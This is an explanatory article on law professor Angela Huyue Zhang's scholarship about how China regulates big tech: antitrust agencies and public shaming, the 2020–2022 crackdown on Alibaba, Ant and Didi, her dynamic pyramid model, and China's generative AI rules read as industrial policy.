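# Angela Huyue Zhang on how China regulates big tech and generative AI

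## Zhang's career and her account of Chinese antitrust, to 2021

Angela Huyue Zhang is a professor of law at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how the Chinese state regulates companies, especially large technology firms. She began with antitrust, the law against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers, then turned to Beijing's crackdown on its internet companies and, most recently, to its rules for artificial intelligence. Throughout this work, she has tried to explain why Chinese regulation takes the form it does. She starts from the institutions, asking which agency is handling a case, what its officials want from it, and who could stop them. Many Western observers instead see the Chinese government as a single actor with a plan. In 2021, Zhang told ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the tensions between China and the United States were institutional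 and that none of them were ideological.

Zhang grew up in a "second-tier" mainland Chinese city and was the first in her family to attend college, according to the USC profile *From TikTok to tech policy* (Hardesty, 2026). She earned her first law degree at Peking University in 2004 and a doctorate on the economics of Chinese antitrust law at the University of Chicago in 2011. Her adviser was Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. When she took up the subject at Chicago in 2006, China was still drafting its antitrust statute. She practised bankruptcy law in New York and antitrust law in Brussels and London, then taught at King's College London from 2013 and at the University of Hong Kong from 2017, where she directed the Centre for Chinese Law. She has been at USC since 2024.

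### How Chinese regulation is organised

Communist Party leaders set priorities for the Chinese government, and the ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, carry them out through rules, permits and penalties. A signal from those leaders can start or stop enforcement across an industry. Without one, the ministries have considerable discretion, and they compete for authority because their powers overlap. A state-owned telephone company, for instance, answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as its industry regulator, to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) as its shareholder, and to the antitrust agency for how it treats competitors.

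Courts seldom decide these cases. A 2014 reform made it easier to sue the government, and the number of suits rose, but Zhang does not think it changed much for big companies. In *Angela Zhang on why the West should pay more attention*, she told Marquis that the antitrust agency sits inside a large ministry with many other powers, and that a company that expects to deal with that ministry for years is reluctant to fight it in court. An agency can therefore investigate, prosecute and judge the same case.

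Two agencies matter most for technology firms. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has enforced antitrust law since 2018. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public-facing AI services.

The Anti-Monopoly Law dates only from 2007 and took effect in August 2008. Zheng (2023), in *The Chinese Antitrust Paradox*, notes that, oddly, the government adopted the law when it had itself closed many key sectors to competition, through its agencies and its own companies. For the first ten years, three bodies shared enforcement. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handled conduct that affected prices, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce handled other anti-competitive conduct. In 2018 the government merged their antitrust units into SAMR.

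### Agencies with aims of their own

In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*, Zhang (2021) argues that this fragmentation explains much of what puzzles outsiders about Chinese antitrust. Companies rarely sue, so the main limits on an agency come from within the bureaucracy. The agency's mission, culture and structure shape which cases it brings and how it resolves them.

The NDRC is her main example. It descends from the State Planning Commission, which had enormous power when China was a planned economy, but its price-control departments lost much of their power as markets spread. In a Q&A on OUPblog, her publisher's blog, she describes antitrust as their "golden opportunity" to return to policymaking. The officials continued to act as price supervisors, choosing strategic sectors and everyday consumer goods and pressing companies to lower their prices. Antitrust agencies elsewhere more often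 order a company to stop the offending conduct and leave the price to competition.

Rival ministries could block them. In 2011 the NDRC was investigating China Telecom and China Unicom, two large companies owned by the central government, for charging competing internet providers discriminatory prices. SASAC worried about the value of state assets, and MIIT thought the NDRC was intruding on its jurisdiction. After about six months of this dispute, the NDRC announced the investigation on China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, surprising both the companies and the other ministries. Public opinion sided with the NDRC, and MIIT hit back through an affiliated newspaper. The Chinese press called it a fight among the gods, Zhang recounted on *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism, With Dr. Angela Zhang*, a podcast from ITIF, a Washington think tank. The companies offered concessions,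 and the NDRC suspended the case without fining them.

Zhang uses such episodes to explain a common foreign complaint, that Chinese antitrust singles out foreign companies. She doubts that any agency planned to do so. State-owned firms had protectors in the ministries, and until late 2020 the central government had told regulators to go easy on China's internet companies. Foreign firms had neither protection, so they were easier targets. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test. Zhang concedes that outsiders can neither verify nor refute a claim of discrimination, because few details are published and there are almost no court challenges. The result for a foreign company may be much the same whether or not the discrimination was intended.

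### The infant formula case

The 2011 television announcement was an early use of a technique that Zhang studied closely, first in an article and then in the book. In *Strategic Public Shaming*, Zhang (2018) collected the ten antitrust investigations of listed companies, involving 95 firms, that the NDRC had closed by the end of 2015. Chinese law let the agency choose whether and when to disclose an investigation. It usually waited until the firm had disclosed the investigation or the decision was ready. In three cases the agency disclosed the investigation first, through CCTV or the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and in all three it had met strong resistance.

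The best documented of them concerns infant formula. In 2013 the NDRC was investigating several producers for resale price maintenance, which means dictating the prices shops may charge. Biostime, a Chinese company, defended itself fiercely, while Meiji of Japan volunteered its evidence. On 1 July CCTV reported the investigation, naming only Biostime and dwelling on its high prices. The next day the *People's Daily* named several others, but some firms under investigation appeared in neither report.

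Zhang used an event study to measure the damage. For each share, she estimated how its return normally moved with the market over 120 earlier trading days, using the formula R = α + βM, where R is the share's return and M is the return of the market index. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return, and the cumulative effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the announcement. The table shows her three-day figures, which start one trading day before the announcement, alongside the fines that the NDRC imposed in August.

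| Company (parent) | Named by | Fine, % of revenue | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostime | CCTV and *People's Daily* | 6 | −22% |
| Mead Johnson | *People's Daily* | 4 | −5% |
| Abbott | *People's Daily* | 3 | −2% |
| Dumex (Danone) | *People's Daily* | 3 | −1% |
| Fonterra | neither | 3 | 0% |
| Wyeth (Nestlé) | *People's Daily* | 0 | 0% |
| Meiji | neither | 0 | 0% |
| Beingmate | neither | 0 | +11% |

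The small share price movements at Abbott, Danone and Nestlé mean little, since only 5 to 7% of their revenue came from China. Beingmate is a better comparison for Biostime because both sold only in mainland China and depended mainly on infant formula. Yet Beingmate's shares rose, apparently because investors did not know that it was under investigation too. They started to fall on 4 July, when the company admitted that it was.

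Biostime lost about 4.39 billion yuan of market value in those three days, 27 times its eventual fine of 162.9 million yuan. The ratio somewhat overstates the broadcast's effect. Nine of the 22 percentage points were lost on the last trading day before it, perhaps because Biostime had already disclosed the investigation. Counting only the first two trading days after the broadcast lowers the ratio to roughly 16, though the shares dropped another 19% on the third. Part of the loss must also reflect the fine and price cuts that investors expected. Biostime's shares rose 7% when the NDRC announced the actual penalty.

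The evidence that defiant firms got more publicity is thinner. An anonymous NDRC official told Zhang that cooperation decided how much exposure each firm got, but the agency's published decision also cited the severity of Biostime's violations. The pattern also had exceptions, since the *People's Daily* named Wyeth, which had supplied important evidence and escaped a fine, while neither report mentioned Fonterra, which was fined 3%.

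Companies still seem to have learned not to resist. Lawyers told Zhang that they used these cases to warn clients against a vigorous defence. When regional offices of the NDRC raided luxury-car makers and their dealers in 2014 and 2015, the firms admitted fault at once and cut the price of spare parts before any ruling. SAMR later took over enforcement of the antitrust law, kept the same method, and used it against the e-commerce company Alibaba in 2020.

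### One company or many?

The second half of Zhang's argument concerns Chinese companies abroad, where their ties to the state create a problem for foreign regulators. EU rules require companies to notify the European Commission of a merger when their turnover passes certain thresholds, and the Commission then assesses how much of the market the merged business would hold. For both steps, if the buyer is a Chinese state-owned company, the Commission has to decide whether to count that company alone or every company the Chinese state owns in the same industry.

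The question of whether to count the firms as one had arisen in five acquisitions by the time Zhang (2012) took it up in *The Single-Entity Theory*. Counting them as one makes their mergers look bigger, but it could also protect them in a cartel case, since the parts of a single company cannot conspire with one another.

The Commission gave its firmest answer in 2016, when it cleared a joint venture between the French utility EDF and China General Nuclear Power (CGN) connected with the Hinkley Point nuclear plant in Britain. According to Law360's *Applying EU Merger Control To Chinese State-Owned Entities*, the Commission read Chinese law as supporting the view that SASAC controls CGN's commercial strategy and can coordinate it with other state energy firms, so it treated CGN and those firms as one company. Emch (2016) warned in *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions*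 that, as a result, a Chinese state firm with little or no business in Europe might have to notify the Commission of its deals.

In *The Antitrust Paradox of China, Inc* (2017), Zhang argued that regulators should assess how far the state's coordination has actually reduced competition, rather than apply a yes-or-no test. SASAC had about 800 employees in 2021 to oversee 96 central companies, and thousands of other state firms belong to local governments with interests of their own. On her account, the Commission's approach is too broad because it lumps together companies that really compete. It also misses some purchases, because EU merger review covers only those that confer control. A state firm can therefore buy minority stakes unexamined, or buy through an affiliate that it does not formally control. She proposed limiting merger review to questions of competition and dealing with worries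 about the Chinese state through the separate screening of foreign investment.

Other specialists disagree about the remedy. Riley, in *Nuking Misconceptions*, holds that the EU Merger Regulation already provides a clear framework for judging whether a state firm is independent. *Invisible Hand* makes the same criticism as Zhang, that the Commission has been inconsistent and has looked at ownership while neglecting Chinese institutions, but it recommends applying the single-entity theory more systematically. Zhang's case also has a gap. SASAC's staff is too small to run 96 companies from day to day, but SASAC or the Party might still be able to coordinate two of them on a deal that Beijing cared about, and the Commission was trying to assess that power.

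American courts faced a similar difficulty when US buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices. The producers admitted coordinating but said their government had compelled them to do so to avoid anti-dumping charges. Agreeing on prices helped them avoid the trade penalties they risked by competing hard, but it broke antitrust law. Zhang argued that judges should defer to the US executive branch, which can weigh the country's trade interests against its antitrust interests.

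### Antitrust as an answer to sanctions

The last part of the book covers the trade and technology conflict that began under the first Trump administration, in which the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Zhang argues that Beijing can respond through antitrust, and that merger review is the most convenient tool. A deal between two foreign companies can need Chinese approval if they sell in China, and SAMR can stop it without forbidding it by delaying its review until the parties' contract expires. Qualcomm's bid for the Dutch chipmaker NXP collapsed while waiting for Chinese approval, as did Intel's bid for the Israeli chipmaker Tower after the book was published.

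In Zhang's account, Chinese agencies compete for authority, yet Beijing can still use them against Washington. Part of the explanation is that merger review, as she describes it, proceeds by consensus among the antitrust authority, industry regulators and industrial policy planners. A foreign chip deal therefore passes through ministries that have their own reasons to obstruct it, even without a grand plan. The consensus process also makes retaliation hard to prove, because a review that merely runs late produces no reasoned decision.

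Zhang expected Beijing to use antitrust as a weapon only sparingly. China needed American investment, and American companies with investments there lobbied against harsher sanctions, so she predicted at most a "limited war". She saw some hope in the standoff because each side, in her phrase, holds the other's companies hostage, and so both have something to lose. On this reasoning, Western governments should keep admitting Chinese investment, because a complete separation would deprive them of leverage and leave Western firms in China exposed.

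Reviewers received the book well. Kang, a trade and antitrust lawyer in Seoul, accepted its main claims, including the one about sanctions, in the review *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*. Kang also valued its warning that politicised Western pressure could end up hurting Western companies in China. Kwok (2024), in *Chinese antitrust exceptionalism*, called the book "timely and significant". The sharper disagreement is among EU merger specialists.

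A disclosure in December 2026 about an older decision bears on the sanctions claim. In 2020, Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, needed SAMR's approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose technology links thousands of processors. SAMR attached seven conditions and kept two of them confidential. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, now says that Nvidia's top lawyer privately told Congress that the company had promised to keep critical technology out of the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) notes that Moolenaar did not identify the technology, and that nobody has established whether the promise was one of the two secret conditions.

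If Moolenaar's account is right, Beijing used a merger review to influence where an American company keeps its technology, which goes well beyond protecting competition. That supports Zhang's view of how much leverage the law gives Beijing. It is weaker evidence of retaliation, because nothing in the disclosure ties the promise to a particular US sanction, and several of the public conditions, such as those on bundling and on compatibility with rivals' equipment, address ordinary antitrust concerns. The public condition that Nvidia keep supplying customers in China on fair terms does bear directly on the chip conflict. According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*, Nvidia may ask to be released six years after the conditions took effect, and SAMR will decide whether to agree.

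## The tech crackdown and the dynamic pyramid model, 2020–2024

Beijing's instruction to go easy on Chinese internet companies held until late 2020, then broke down within weeks. The campaign that followed, usually known as the tech crackdown, lasted about eighteen months and is the subject of Zhang's second book, *High Wire* (2024).

### The crackdown and its end

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai attacking Chinese financial regulation and accusing the state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality. Ma also controlled Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that ran the payment app Alipay and arranged small loans. Ant was about to raise $37 billion, according to Fortune (2021), in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the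 listing.

On 24 December SAMR announced that it was investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to choose between its platforms and those of its rivals. It fined the company about $2.8 billion in April 2021. The law allowed a fine of 1 to 10% of annual sales, and SAMR chose 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales, according to The China Project's *Alibaba fined $2.8 billion in landmark antitrust case*. That implies sales of about $70 billion, so the maximum fine would have been about $7 billion. A later fine on Meituan, the largest food delivery company, brought the total for the two companies to $3.3 billion.

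The CAC's main target was Didi, a ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi listed in New York, the CAC announced a cybersecurity investigation. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year, Didi had said it would leave the New York exchange. Other agencies took action on video games, working conditions and private tutoring.

Zhang writes in *High Wire* that by March 2022, China's tech giants had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak in early 2021. That month Vice Premier Liu He urged regulators to be more "predictable", and investors took this to mean the worst was over. Fortune (2022) reported that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares jumped 41%. In May the company was still worth $254 billion, down from $837 billion in October 2020.

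### Who knows what, and who wants what

Zhang developed her first explanation during the crackdown. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, calls it the HAPPY model, in which the process is hierarchical, the leadership adaptable, the regulators parochial and the firms pliant, and the public has to "yelp" to be heard. *High Wire* reworks this into the "dynamic pyramid model", which consists of a hierarchical structure, a volatile process and a fragile outcome. The model is pictured as acrobats forming a human pyramid on a tightrope. Yan (2025), in the review *High Wire*, traces this image to a remark by the political scientist Andrew Nathan about authoritarian regimes.

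The top Party leaders stand at the apex of the pyramid. They can mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and they want economic growth, social stability and national pride, which sometimes conflict. But they are generalists, and they depend on reports from below to know what is going on in a particular industry.

The agencies know far more. Their officials want to protect their agencies' powers, but above all they want to avoid mistakes, because their superiors decide their careers. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, has made many officials reluctant to start anything new.

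Companies lobby regulators to leave them alone, and Zhang identifies two kinds of go-between. "Political intermediaries" are well-connected investors who stand to lose money if a regulator intervenes. Ant's shareholders, for example, included entities tied to the political elite, as well as the national pension fund and several state banks. "Information intermediaries" are academics and former officials who know what the agencies are thinking. Lobbying can work even during a crackdown. In November 2020 SAMR drafted guidelines that would have let it skip defining the relevant market in difficult platform cases. The market definition often decides whether a company counts as dominant. The final guidelines left out this exception.

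Consumers, merchants, couriers and drivers are at the bottom of the pyramid. They feel the harm first, but their individual claims are small and censorship limits their public complaints. They often get attention only through a scandal or a protest. One delivery driver set himself on fire in a dispute over pay.

### Why regulation swings

The cycle begins when China's leaders signal support for an industry. In 2015 the State Council launched Internet Plus, a plan to spread digital technology through the economy. The founder of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had first proposed the idea. In its annual reports from 2018 to 2020, the government called for "tolerant and cautious" regulation of platforms. Agencies followed this lead and had little reason to report bad news about an industry their leaders liked, so problems built up without the leaders learning how serious they were.

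Eventually a crisis gets the top leaders' attention. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, had been drafting tighter rules for companies like Ant since 2018. After Ma publicly challenged the financial regulators, they took the matter to the country's top leaders, and a newspaper affiliated with the central bank published rebuttals for three days. On 31 October a committee headed by Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face the same rules. On 11 December the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, made antitrust and preventing the "excessive expansion of capital" a priority for the whole government.

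Such signals are seldom precise. An official readout of a meeting on the platform economy, translated by Pekingnology, includes instructions for officials to oppose monopoly and also to give development and regulation equal importance. During a campaign, though, doing too much is safer for an official than doing too little. Agencies have to show loyalty, and one that holds back may lose influence to another. In January 2021 the central bank issued draft rules on online payments that raised the possibility of breaking up companies. It had no power to enforce antitrust law, and the law gave no basis for breaking up a firm that had abused its dominance. MIIT, which also lacked antitrust powers, started its own six-month campaign, partly to stop platforms from blocking one another's links.

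Few companies go to court, so little restrains the agencies until the leaders notice the damage. This also takes time, because information about a failing policy travels up the same hierarchy. "That information tend to be lost or be distorted," Zhang told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. The correction is therefore abrupt. Zhang sees the same sequence in China's handling of Covid-19, which went from early suppression of doctors' warnings to severe lockdowns and then their sudden end.

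Zhang uses "fragility" to mean that the results are unstable and often work against the regulators' own aims. Investors who cannot predict what regulators will do next pull out, so fewer new companies get money to challenge established ones. Strict data rules raise costs for all firms but burden small ones more. Investors also remain easily alarmed. In May 2021 Meituan lost $26 billion of market value in two days after its chief executive posted an ancient poem that investors read as criticism of the government. In December 2023, long after the easing, a draft rule on video games set off another sell-off. Zhang told The Wire China that the gaming regulator had not expected this and that agencies now had to be extremely cautious. Their caution allows problems to build up again, which leads to the next swing in policy.

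In Zhang's account of the feedback, regulators retreat for a while after a crackdown. Yeo, in a review of *High Wire* for the journal *Pacific Affairs*, instead describes the loss of market confidence as a justification for the party-state to intervene more.

### The Alibaba case

As early as 2015, Alibaba's rival JD.com complained to the antitrust authorities about the "choose one from two" policy, which forced merchants to pick a single platform. The authorities used weaker laws with low maximum fines, and the companies paid the fines and continued the practice. This fits the hierarchy Zhang describes, because the leaders favoured the platforms, Alibaba had influential shareholders, and the merchants had little voice.

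Five years later, after the signal from the top leadership, SAMR completed its investigation of Alibaba in four months, though large dominance cases had previously taken years. Along with the fine, it issued non-binding "administrative guidance" containing sixteen requests, on matters ranging from data protection to how Alibaba treated consumers. The requests closely matched SAMR's other responsibilities, and Zhang thinks the agency was using the case to extend its authority beyond antitrust.

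SAMR's announcement that it was investigating Alibaba hurt the company far more than the fine. The one-sentence notice on SAMR's website sent Alibaba's shares down more than 13% on the next trading day, erasing over $100 billion in market value, more than 35 times the eventual fine. The shares rose when the fine came, as Biostime's had in 2013. Zhang believes SAMR intended the damage, because it had never before announced an investigation that way. According to the HKU Centre for Chinese Law, she considered it a "very Chinese" case in which the government cared less about the money than about a display of cooperation.

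Alibaba and its three largest rivals lost nearly $200 billion in market value in two trading sessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what's next for Chinese tech* (2020). An event study in City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Big Tech in China* found that opening antitrust investigations significantly reduced the value of the Chinese platforms they targeted. Neither finding establishes what SAMR intended. Investors had just watched Ant's listing collapse, and the losses at Alibaba's rivals suggest that they were pricing in a wider campaign as well as reacting to one blunt sentence.

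Alibaba promised to spend billions to lower merchants' costs, but it remained dominant. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that Alibaba and Didi had lost only "a little bit" of market share and that the competitive landscape had hardly changed.

### Antitrust, data and labour

*High Wire* gives a chapter to each of these three fields, and in each Zhang finds that regulators did little for years and then rushed to act. For years Alibaba and Tencent bought hundreds of companies without notifying the antitrust authority. They used offshore holding structures of doubtful legality, and no agency wanted to seem to legitimise those structures by approving a deal. From late 2020 SAMR reviewed these past purchases, but the maximum fine for failing to notify was only 500,000 yuan, and it unwound none of them.

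SAMR's boldest merger decisions also changed less than they seemed to. In July 2021 it blocked a merger between Huya and Douyu, the two largest video game streaming sites. Tencent already had sole control of Huya and joint control of Douyu, and it kept both. The same month, SAMR unconditionally approved Tencent's purchase of Sogou, a search engine with over 700 million users.

By 2021, China had passed several strict data laws but opened few investigations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had reportedly urged Didi to delay its New York listing until a security review was complete. Didi went ahead, and the CAC retaliated. It then drafted rules requiring companies with large amounts of data to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. A little-known office thus became a gatekeeper for Chinese companies seeking foreign capital.

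Labour rules followed a similar course. A 2015 draft would have required ride-hailing companies to sign employment contracts with drivers, but the final rules left the type of contract open. Then, in May 2021, eight ministries summoned ten transport platforms and told them to treat drivers better. In July, SAMR and six other ministries issued guidelines on couriers' pay and conditions. Zhang doubts that workers will necessarily gain, because many couriers work through contractors, judges are reluctant to treat them as employees, and higher costs could mean fewer jobs.

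When the crackdown began, platforms had long been doing much of the regulating themselves. Fraud was common and legal protection weak, so they built their own safeguards. Alipay, for example, held a buyer's payment until the goods arrived. *High Wire* also argues that fear of state intervention has led platforms to give users a say in some of their decisions, and that authoritarian regulation can thereby encourage more democratic self-government. Yeo accepts the first point but rejects the second, arguing that the companies are mainly protecting themselves.

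The courts also gave the platforms what HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024) calls "indispensable judicial support". This is partly because city and provincial governments control the staffing and budgets of their courts, and the large platforms matter to local economies. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, dropped one unfair competition case after Tencent had it moved to Shenzhen, Tencent's home city. Zhang collected more than 1,000 judgments involving platforms, but Yan complains that she makes little use of them. A count of who won, and where, would have tested the claim of favouritism much better than individual cases can.

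### Hard technology and a larger state

Zhang argues that the crackdown also redirected money. Chinese officials distinguish consumer internet services from "hard" technology such as chips, operating systems and robotics, which they want so that China depends less on the United States. In December 2020 the *People's Daily* criticized tech companies for fighting over online grocery sales instead of advancing science. In response, Meituan raised $10 billion for delivery robots and driverless vehicles, and Alibaba promised $1 billion for developers and start-ups in cloud computing.

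Some of Zhang's evidence that the crackdown changed where tech companies invested predates Jack Ma's speech. She counts $28 billion that Alibaba pledged for cloud computing, but the company announced this in April 2020, six months before the speech. Tencent promised its $70 billion for digital infrastructure in May 2020. Zhang acknowledges that the companies had been moving in this direction for some time, and US sanctions on Huawei and ZTE had already given them a reason to. The crackdown probably strengthened the shift, but it is hard to say by how much.

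Her assessment also became more negative. In 2022 she thought the crackdown had restored some balance between innovation and regulation and had brought the companies' interests closer to the government's. Two years later, in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she found "few, if any, positive outcomes". She told Hendrix that the crackdown may have widened China's technology gap with the United States. Alibaba and Tencent had lost much of their value just as the AI boom was enriching their American rivals, so they had less to invest in the technologies the government wanted.

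Meanwhile, the state gained power. SAMR's antitrust bureau rose in rank and planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150. Government-backed funds bought more "golden shares", tiny stakes that come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions, including mergers and listings. Zhang warns against overstating the importance of golden shares, because they predate the crackdown and have so far applied mainly to social media and video companies, where the government wants control over content.

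### China, the United States and Europe

American and European regulators were also turning against large technology companies in these years, over many of the same complaints. Zhang therefore considers China's reasons for regulating fairly ordinary and its methods unusual. The European Union was writing detailed obligations for large platforms in advance, through a long legislative process. In the United States, a judge dismissed antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure, while in China, Alibaba thanked its regulator for the fine it received.

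Courts, a free press and independent agencies make a sudden crackdown harder, and they also make it harder to ignore complaints for years. But Yan notes that the book gives only a brief and indefinite answer to whether China is exceptional. Zhang has since made the answer less clear. She told Hendrix that US policy towards Chinese technology shows the same three features, because presidents can act quickly on national security with little judicial oversight, and she cited the repeated reversals over banning TikTok. If she is right, the model describes what happens when executive power goes largely unchecked, and China is the most thorough example.

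### Was it an attack on private business?

Many Western commentators saw the crackdown as the Party reasserting control over entrepreneurs who had grown too powerful. The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette argued that inequality and gaps in regulation were old problems, so the sudden campaign had more to do with giving officials a chance to prove their loyalty before the 2022 Party Congress. More favourable observers held that China was catching up with the West in regulating real abuses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) likewise describes the authorities as steadily gaining competence and expertise.

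Zhang thinks both sides have a point, but she calls the idea of a deliberate assault "overly simplistic". Her best evidence is Ant. Banks supplied about 98% of the money Ant lent, so they carried most of the risk while Ant earned fees. The central bank, which would have had to deal with the consequences if Ant failed, had recently seen opaque private financial groups collapse. It had already been trying to regulate Ant for two years when Ma spoke.

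This account explains convincingly why the central bank wanted to stop Ant, but it does less to explain why the leaders then extended the campaign to food delivery, games and tutoring. Zhang herself cites reports that the leaders were uneasy about Ant's politically connected investors, which is a political motive. Her account of agencies competing to display loyalty is also close to Naughton and Blanchette's. The remaining dispute is mostly about what Xi and a few others intended, for which there is very little public evidence. Yan finds her "quite diplomatic" on Xi's role.

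Yan's deeper objection is to the word "regulation" itself. Yan recalls that before the CAC existed, police kept rooms in the offices of Chinese internet companies and could unplug the broadband connection. Companies must now host Party branches as well. In Yan's view, a model built from agencies, rules and incentives makes the system sound more like Western regulation than it is. But Zhang's focus on institutions explains why the central bank, SAMR and the CAC behaved differently, which Party control alone cannot explain.

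### Explaining a swing and predicting one

Well before the easing, a July 2021 draft by Zhang, also titled *Agility Over Stability*, described the general pattern of policy moving between "very lax and very harsh enforcement". The published article adds that the costs of the campaign "may cause regulators to relax". That sentence cannot count as a forecast, because the article appeared in February 2023, according to HKU Law's *Angela Zhang on Agility Over Stability* (2023), eleven months after Liu He's statement.

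The model is weakest at predicting timing. It requires a crisis serious enough to reach the leaders, but offers no way of recognising one in advance. When drivers for a Didi carpooling service murdered passengers in 2018, regulators responded to public anger by tightening only the rules on ride-hailing. Two years later, a speech attacking bankers set off a campaign across the whole tech sector. Easing is just as hard to predict. Online peer-to-peer lending, which matched savers with borrowers, also grew in a regulatory vacuum, until a fraud at one lender cost some 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan. The authorities cracked down, had all but closed the industry by late 2020, and did not relent afterwards.

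Yeo therefore leaves the conditions for a swing as a question for future research. Zhang's prediction that AI regulation will stay lax "until something really bad happened" also leaves those conditions unspecified. The model is more useful for predicting the sequence and direction of enforcement. It implies that agencies will do too little before a signal from the top and too much after it, and that the signal will come before the wave of cases. If an agency launched a harsh campaign against a favoured industry on its own initiative, that would be evidence against the model.

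Events since the book have not settled the matter. In the summer of 2025, JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba spent heavily on discounts to compete in rapid delivery, and regulators intervened, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025). That October, the authorities began a campaign against excessive competition among platforms, with a list of 49 prohibited practices. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) reports that they tried it first on hotels and restaurants. Starting with two industries and a written list is much more careful than their approach in 2020. Zhang's point that the last crackdown left regulators wary would explain this restraint, but the pendulum swing she describes would also have explained a harsh response.

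## Generative AI rules as industrial policy, from 2023

China was also among the first countries to write rules for AI. Zhang reads them largely as industrial policy in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper drafted in early 2024, while many foreign observers took them as a sign that the state was tightening control again. In Zhang's account, the government strictly controls the political content of AI services and otherwise uses law to help the companies grow. Officials had seen during the crackdown that harsh regulation could hurt investment, and by 2023 the economy was weak.

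### The rules

The first set of rules, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos and products that a user sees. The Party worried that personalised feeds would displace the news it wanted people to read. The rules require platforms to be open about their algorithms, to let users control personalisation and to spread "positive energy". A company whose algorithm can influence public opinion must also file it with the CAC. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that platforms added a way to turn recommendations off. They considered the duty to spread positive energy too vague to enforce.

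Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, requiring labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for the services that make it. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and in April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. They require a service that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Zhang calls this a licensing requirement and says no other country had one.

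The final text was much milder than the draft:

| Duty of the AI provider | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and output | Ensure that they are true and accurate | Take appropriate measures and exercise due care |
| Model that produces illegal content | Retrain it within three months | No three-month deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | May warn them or limit some functions instead |

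The final rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, which leaves out research, internal tools and many business applications. They kept the draft's duty to uphold "core socialist values". According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese scholars had proposed specific changes to the draft at roundtables and in articles, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly for similar ones.

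### Law as a signal

Zhang argues that the Chinese government has no strong commitment to strict AI regulation because it invests in the AI companies it regulates, supplies them with data and buys their products, especially facial recognition systems. She adds that competition with the United States weakens that commitment further, and that AI's harms, such as job losses and breaches of privacy, had not yet threatened social stability.

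To explain what the rules do instead, Zhang draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams. In most theories, people obey the law because they fear punishment or feel a duty to obey. McAdams adds that a law can change behaviour by giving people information and helping them coordinate, which he calls the expressive power of law. Drivers all gain from keeping to the same side of the road, for example, so a rule that picks a side needs little enforcement.

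Zhang thinks this power is especially strong in China. Agencies and courts study new laws for hints about what their superiors want, and so do companies. Omissions can also be informative. A 2015 draft of the foreign investment law would have tightened control over the offshore structures that internet companies used to raise money abroad. The 2019 law left those provisions out, and investors concluded that the government would tolerate the structures. A law is also a more credible signal than a speech, because several ministries usually have to agree on it.

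On this view, the changes made between April and July 2023 mattered more than the duties that remained. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final text, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, which all promote AI. Investors could infer that officials who wanted growth had prevailed over those who wanted control, and regulators and judges that strict enforcement would be unwelcome.

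Several articles of the Interim Measures promote the industry directly. They encourage companies, universities and industry associations to work together, and call for shared training data, better use of computing power and a Chinese role in international rule-making. Zhang links these articles to a surge in official activity. By late August 2023, the city of Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations. The science ministry approved 25 public computing platforms that year, and in 2024 at least 17 city governments reportedly promised start-ups vouchers for computing time.

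The Interim Measures may not have caused much of this. Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed laws to promote AI in 2022, and Beijing published its plan for generative AI two months before the final text of the Measures. Local governments already knew what the leadership wanted, because the State Council had issued a national AI plan in 2017. Zhang accepts that competition among cities and companies has driven much of China's progress, and that "interim" rules are a weak commitment. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, found that local rules promote the industry while central rules both promote and restrict it. This supports Zhang's reading of local policy more strongly than her reading of the central rules.

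### How lenient were the regulators?

Zhang's second claim is that the rules offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public. They largely repeat duties from existing laws and leave the difficult questions open. For instance, the rules bar providers from infringing intellectual property when they train a model but do not define when training counts as infringement. She also wrote in early 2024 that nobody had yet used China's AI rules to hold a company liable for such harms.

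On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies received permission to launch their services. By January 2024, more than 40 models and applications had approval. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their security assessment with a local CAC office.

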